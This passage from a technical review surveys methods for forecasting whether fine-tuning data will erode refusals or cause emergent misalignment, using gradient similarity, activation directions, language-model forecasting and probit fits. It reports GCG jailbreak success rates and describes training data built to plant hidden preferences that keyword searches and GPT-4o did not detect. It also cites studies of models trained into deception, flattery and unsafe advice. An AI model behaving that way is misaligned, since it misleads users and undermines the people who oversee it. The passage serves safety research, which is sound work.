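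Fifty and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, needed only one joint run. During the run, they took trial steps on task A alone, recorded what happened to the loss on task B, and computed an affinity score:

1 − L_B(after the step on A) / L_B(before)

Suppose the chat model's refusal loss is 0.50 and a trial training step on maths raises it to 0.55. The score is 1 − 0.55/0.50 = −0.1, which means the step raised the refusal loss by 10%.

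For a small step, the score is roughly η g_A·g_B / L_B by Taylor expansion, the gradient dot product scaled by the learning rate and divided by the current loss. Dividing by the loss can be misleading just after refusal training, when the loss is tiny. If a training step on maths raises the refusal loss from 0.01 to 0.02, the score is −1, although the rise is only a fifth as large as in the first example.

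The score also varies widely from step to step. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) therefore averages it over many steps, but warns that the average may still differ in scale from the real gain of joint training. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) dropped the score when predicting gains for groups of tasks, because it took a lot of computation and predicted the gains of pairs poorly. The average measured gain over all the pairs in a group was more useful, but measuring it requires training every pair.

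*It's a Match!* (2023) compared several affinity scores with the actual gains from joint training on image tasks. Some scores worked for one target task and failed for another. For keypoint detection, one score correlated well with the gains but ranked half of the partner tasks wrongly. No score identified the best partner for predicting surface orientation.

The gains were also highly asymmetric, so one task could help another without getting help in return. The cosine between two gradients can't represent this because it is the same in both directions. The affinity score can, but to first order its two directions differ only because each is divided by a different loss. These results fit Mueller and colleagues' finding that gradient conflict hardly correlated with accuracy on new images.

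### Gradients before and after insecure-code training

Emergent misalignment is harder to predict from gradient similarity because the training examples and the resulting misbehavior have almost nothing in common on the surface. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues' original experiment and the 6,000 matching secure ones. They took models already misaligned by insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to coding, and kept the answers that another model judged clearly misaligned. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

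To reduce computation and storage, they used only the last four blocks of layers. Because the gradient factors into activations and errors, they compressed the two parts separately and stored 64 numbers per layer for each example.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With gradients from the fine-tuned models, the AUC was 0.604 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 0.865 for Mistral-Small-24B. With gradients from the same models before fine-tuning, it was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral.

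With 6,000 examples in each group, the choice of examples would change an AUC by only about 0.005, so the AUCs measured before fine-tuning probably do differ from chance. But some are above chance and others below it. In Mistral, secure code initially resembled the harmful answers slightly more than insecure code did, so a developer who relied on the score would have flagged the wrong dataset. Larger models didn't reliably improve the AUC either. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder before fine-tuning, it rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell at 32 billion.

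Even the earlier figures seem to have depended on harmful answers from the misaligned models, which a developer wouldn't have before training. Those answers didn't always work across models. The fine-tuned Mistral model scored 0.832 with Qwen's answers, but the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.247 with Mistral's, meaning it mostly ranked secure code above insecure code.

Training may create most of the signal. Once a model has learned to write insecure code, a secure example produces a larger error, and its gradient opposes the changes that fine-tuning made. If some of those changes also cause the harmful answers, the gradient will oppose those answers too. Before fine-tuning, there are no such changes to reverse. Reddy and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits Nadaf's measurements at the first training step, where insecure code differed only slightly from the same code written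 for teaching.

### Filtering out examples that erode refusals

The same gradient method was better at predicting ordinary erosion. Reddy and colleagues applied it to the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3's fine-tuning data. They computed the gradients with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model they hadn't trained on this data, and compared them with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Scoring all the examples took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of the unsafe answers and trained three other small models on the rest.

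The table gives success rates for GCG, an attack that searches for a string to add to a harmful request so that the model complies.

| Examples removed | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
| Random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| 20% that a language model judged least safe | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| 20% ranked highest by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% |
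| 20% with gradients closest to unsafe answers | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% |

Over-refusal on Qwen was 65.3% without filtering and 65.1% with it, so the model wasn't simply refusing more. Performance on maths, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same or improved. The scores used for filtering came from a different, smaller model before any training on the data, so they were true forecasts.

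The drop in attack success was modest, since most attacks that worked before still worked. Removing 40% of the data for Llama-3.2-1B brought the attack success rate back up to 39%. Even at the 20% setting, the filter had removed about 40% of the examples from two safety datasets in the mixture, and some of those examples were refusals. A larger cut may therefore remove data that teaches the model to refuse.

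Erosion was easier to foresee partly because the developer knew what to measure. Erosion means more compliance with harmful requests, and public datasets contain thousands of harmful answers that can serve as targets. Before training on insecure code, the developer would have had to guess which unrelated behaviors to measure.

The link between training data and erosion also exists before training. A model begins a direct answer to a harmless question with much the same words it uses when complying with a harmful request, so a training step that strengthens the first can immediately strengthen the second. Secure and insecure answers to the same coding request share most of their text, and the difference between their gradients is small at first. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the indirect link from code to general malice depends more on the particular model and its state of training.

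The filter's test was easier, though. The filter only had to do better than chance on average over about 188,000 removed examples from very different sources, while the insecure-code test compared closely matched examples. Filtering by a score that is weak on individual examples can still improve a large dataset. To show that erosion is inherently easier to predict, researchers would need to test the filter on harmless examples matched as closely as the code examples.

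### Directions in a model's activations

Activations take less computation to obtain than gradients because they need no backward pass through the network. One way to use them is a persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait such as malice or flattery. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced the method. A researcher can find such a direction by subtracting the average activations on responses without the trait from the average on responses that show it.

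*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions, when extracted from early pretraining checkpoints, still steered the finished chat model. A developer can therefore find a direction before fine-tuning and expect it to keep its meaning afterwards.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning shifted a model's activations along a vector for evil behavior. Training data written in the voice of an evil character caused a larger shift than data containing incorrect advice, and the resulting model showed the trait more strongly. The paper compared the fine-tuned model with the starting one, so this result measures spread after training and doesn't predict it.

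Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, compute a similar score before training. They take 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses, and use the difference in average activations as a compliance direction v. The score of a training example is

(h′ − h)·v

where h′ is the average activation over the example's answer and h is the average over the answer the model would have given itself. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), h′ = (3, 2) and h = (2, 1), the score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt is expensive, so DataShield replaces h with the activation at the last token of the prompt. It uses the layer where complying and refusing answers are easiest to tell apart.

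The choice of direction came from an experiment on a model after harmless fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. The model still separated harmful from harmless requests about as clearly as before, but its activations had moved toward compliance. This supports the routing account of Guo and colleagues.

DataShield tested its ranking by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with LoRA on 1,000 Alpaca examples at a time. On a set of direct harmful requests, the starting model's attack success rate was 12.8%. It was 63.8% after training on the highest-scoring examples, 36.8% after random ones and 1.5% after the lowest-scoring ones. The lowest-scoring examples therefore appeared to make the model safer, though over-refusal could produce the same drop.

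Removing the highest-scoring 20% of examples from sets of 10,000 lowered the attack success rate from 61.8% to 26.8% for Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, compared with 9.5% before any fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on Dolly, the rate fell only from 79.0% to 60.0%. The score ranks examples within a dataset, but it doesn't predict whether fine-tuning on the remaining examples will be safe for a particular model. Fine-tuning on unfiltered Alpaca raised the rate to 23.8% for Llama-3-8B and 61.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

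The predictors flag different kinds of data as risky. DataShield tends to flag open-ended questions with longer answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, the filter more often removed direct answers, such as those to simple coding tasks, and the removed examples were clearly shorter in six of the 11 largest parts of the dataset. Both filters can lower attack success, so neither set of surface features is a reliable warning on its own.

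### Predicting particular answers

Zhang and colleagues, who looked for learning-rate schedules that limit emergent misalignment, also used activations to predict which questions a misaligned model would answer badly. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they recorded activations on each test prompt and projected them onto 150 random directions. On questions left out of the fit, a regression on these projections explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning.

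The regression used activations from before training, but it was fit to scores from after training. A developer would have to fine-tune the model and score its answers to many questions before predicting its scores on the rest. The method identifies which questions one misaligned model is likely to answer badly, but it can't predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) imitates training without changing any weights. The method averages the activations at the last token of each training example, multiplies the average by a scaling factor, and adds the result to the starting model's activations while that model answers test questions. The paper tries this on data that looked unrelated to a subject but was built to make the model prefer it. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the data. The table gives the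 share of answers from Qwen3-14B that named the subject as a favorite.

| Subject | Before training | After training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the UK, far too small for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York City. The method took about 450 seconds of GPU time for the panda data, compared with about 2,500 for the actual fine-tuning. But the researchers tried scaling factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so the predictions are better than a developer could expect without knowing the actual results. For safety, the method predicted that 45.1% of answers would be unsafe after training on secure code and 44.9% after training on insecure code. The actual rates were 47.9%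 and 45.4%, so insecure code did no more damage than secure code, and the comparison couldn't test whether the method would predict such damage.

### Having a model read the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of forecasting before training, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning on the dataset will increase the misbehavior by more than harmless fine-tuning usually does. The researchers checked the outcome with 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of misbehavior, each with one misaligned option. They held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so every forecast in it concerned a stronger model and new data.

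Language models did poorly when simply asked for the probability that misbehavior would increase. Across 17 leading models, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. The AUC here is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where misbehavior increased than to one where it didn't. Models that predicted their own behavior scored 0.448.

A more structured method reached 0.801. A language model searches the dataset and writes a short report on any pattern that could corrupt a model, and a second reading scores how coherently the data pushes toward each kind of misbehavior. A simple regression then combines four numbers into a probability:

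- the score for the misbehavior in question;
- the highest score across all 16 kinds;
- how often this misbehavior increased in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how often the starting model already chooses the misaligned option.

Misbehavior increased in about 22% of the test cases. Always forecasting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the method. The method relied almost entirely on the highest score across all kinds of misbehavior, as expected under the persona account. The starting model's own rate of misaligned choices was a poor predictor, with an AUC of 0.410 when used alone.

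The regression needed about 1,000 outcomes from earlier fine-tuning runs before its accuracy leveled off, so it can forecast the outcome for a new dataset only after many other runs have been done. Most of the datasets contained deliberate examples of misbehavior, so the result is stronger evidence about spread from flawed data than about erosion from harmless data.

Reading the data doesn't always reveal its problems. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum caused broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers did.

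Filtering training data with these forecasts can also improve multiple-choice results without clearly improving behavior in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their scores to remove examples from UltraChat, an ordinary conversation dataset, and models fine-tuned on the remaining data chose fewer misaligned options than models trained on the full data. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1 using open-ended conversations, misaligned behavior rose by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the full data, and the error bars overlapped.

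All of these methods require the developer to name the misbehavior, at least roughly. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a way to search for it. A sparse autoencoder is used to find which features differ most between the preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset. Each feature suggests something that training might teach. The method helped show that training on the preference data in Dolci, a public collection, left a model less resistant to prompts that try to bypass its safeguards. The features don't give the probability of each behavior, so the developer still has to run tests.

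### A line between two domains

If training makes a model give unsafe advice about medicine, how often will it give unsafe advice about home repairs? Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the two rates follow a straight line after a probit transform. The transform turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. With Φ⁻¹ for the transform, the relationship is

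Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where α and β are constants that the researchers fit separately for each pair of domains.

Suppose the line has intercept α = −0.5 and slope β = 0.8. If 16%, 50% or 84% of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the line predicts unsafe rates of about 10%, 31% and 62% for home repairs. With a slope of 0.4 and the same intercept, the predictions are 18%, 31% and 46%. The shallower slope predicts less spread only when more than half of the model's medical answers are unsafe.

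The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users. For medicine and home repairs, a single line across all the models and settings explained 97% of the variation on the transformed scale (R² = 0.97). When they predicted one model's results from a line fitted to the others, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. OLMo-3-7B was an exception. When it was trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

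Changing the LoRA rank or weight decay barely changed the slope, with differences of at most 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B. These settings mostly moved models along the same line, so they reduced spread by making the model learn less of the trained behavior. Similarly, in the earlier three-weight example, the tendency on health questions is 0.9 times the tendency on coding requests however long training lasts, because every step changes the shared weight and the coding weight in the same proportion.

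Changing which weights are trained alters the relationship. In every pair of domains tested for unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers of Qwen2.5-14B gave a lower slope than updating all layers, with a median difference of 0.28. Updating early layers sometimes gave a steeper slope than updating all layers. The depth of the updates made little difference for flattery, which appeared in new domains about as often as in the training domain.

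To use the line, a developer first has to fine-tune several models and measure their rates in both domains, then fine-tune the new model and measure its rate in the training domain. This saves only the test in the second domain, which someone must have chosen in advance. The line also comes from models trained on deliberately bad answers, and nobody has shown that refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning follow a similar line.

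Agreement between models may not extend to other kinds of persona. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied personas set by a prompt in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* and found that patterns fitted on one model seldom helped predict another model's responses.

### The predictors compared

The table separates predictors that need only the data and the starting model from those that need some training on the new data. It includes the overlap score, which compares the weight change after training with the directions that matter for refusals, and the covariance rule for combined rewards.

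| Predictor | When a developer can compute it | What it predicted | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's reading of the data, plus a regression | Before training, given results from many earlier runs | Which misbehaviors would increase, with an AUC of 0.801 | Unclear benefit in open-ended conversations |
| Gradient similarity to known unsafe answers | Before training | Examples whose removal lowered attack success from 47.7% to 37.0% | Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% lost the benefit |
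| Activation shift toward compliance | Before training | Which harmless examples weaken refusals most | Attack success stayed at 60% for Llama-3-8B after filtering Dolly |
| Average training activations added to the starting model | Before training, but the researchers chose the scaling factor by its results | Small changes in preference for pandas and the UK | Far too low for Reagan and the wrong direction for New York City |
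| Reward covariance | Before any RL step, from the current model's scored responses | Whether a small step would raise or lower each reward | Negative on under 1% of maths prompts, yet accuracy fell about 14 points from its peak |
| Task affinity score | During joint training, or in trial steps on a copy | The effect of one task's step on another's loss | Poor at predicting the gains of task pairs |
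| Gradient similarity to the model's own misaligned answers | After training | Which code examples were insecure, with AUCs of 0.604 and 0.865 | 0.552 and 0.431 with gradients from before training |
| Activation shift along a persona vector | After training, when measured on the fine-tuned model | Stronger traits in models with larger shifts | Gives no warning before training |
| Activations on test prompts | Before training, but the fit needs scores from after it | 20% to 50% of the variation between questions | Can't predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment |
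| Probit line between domains | After training, given a line fitted to earlier models | Unsafe advice and flattery in a second domain | OLMo-3-7B's slope was far lower in one pair of domains |
| Overlap score | After training, because it uses the weight change | Which datasets were harmful under full fine-tuning | No clear relationship under LoRA, and missed the riskiest Alpaca examples |
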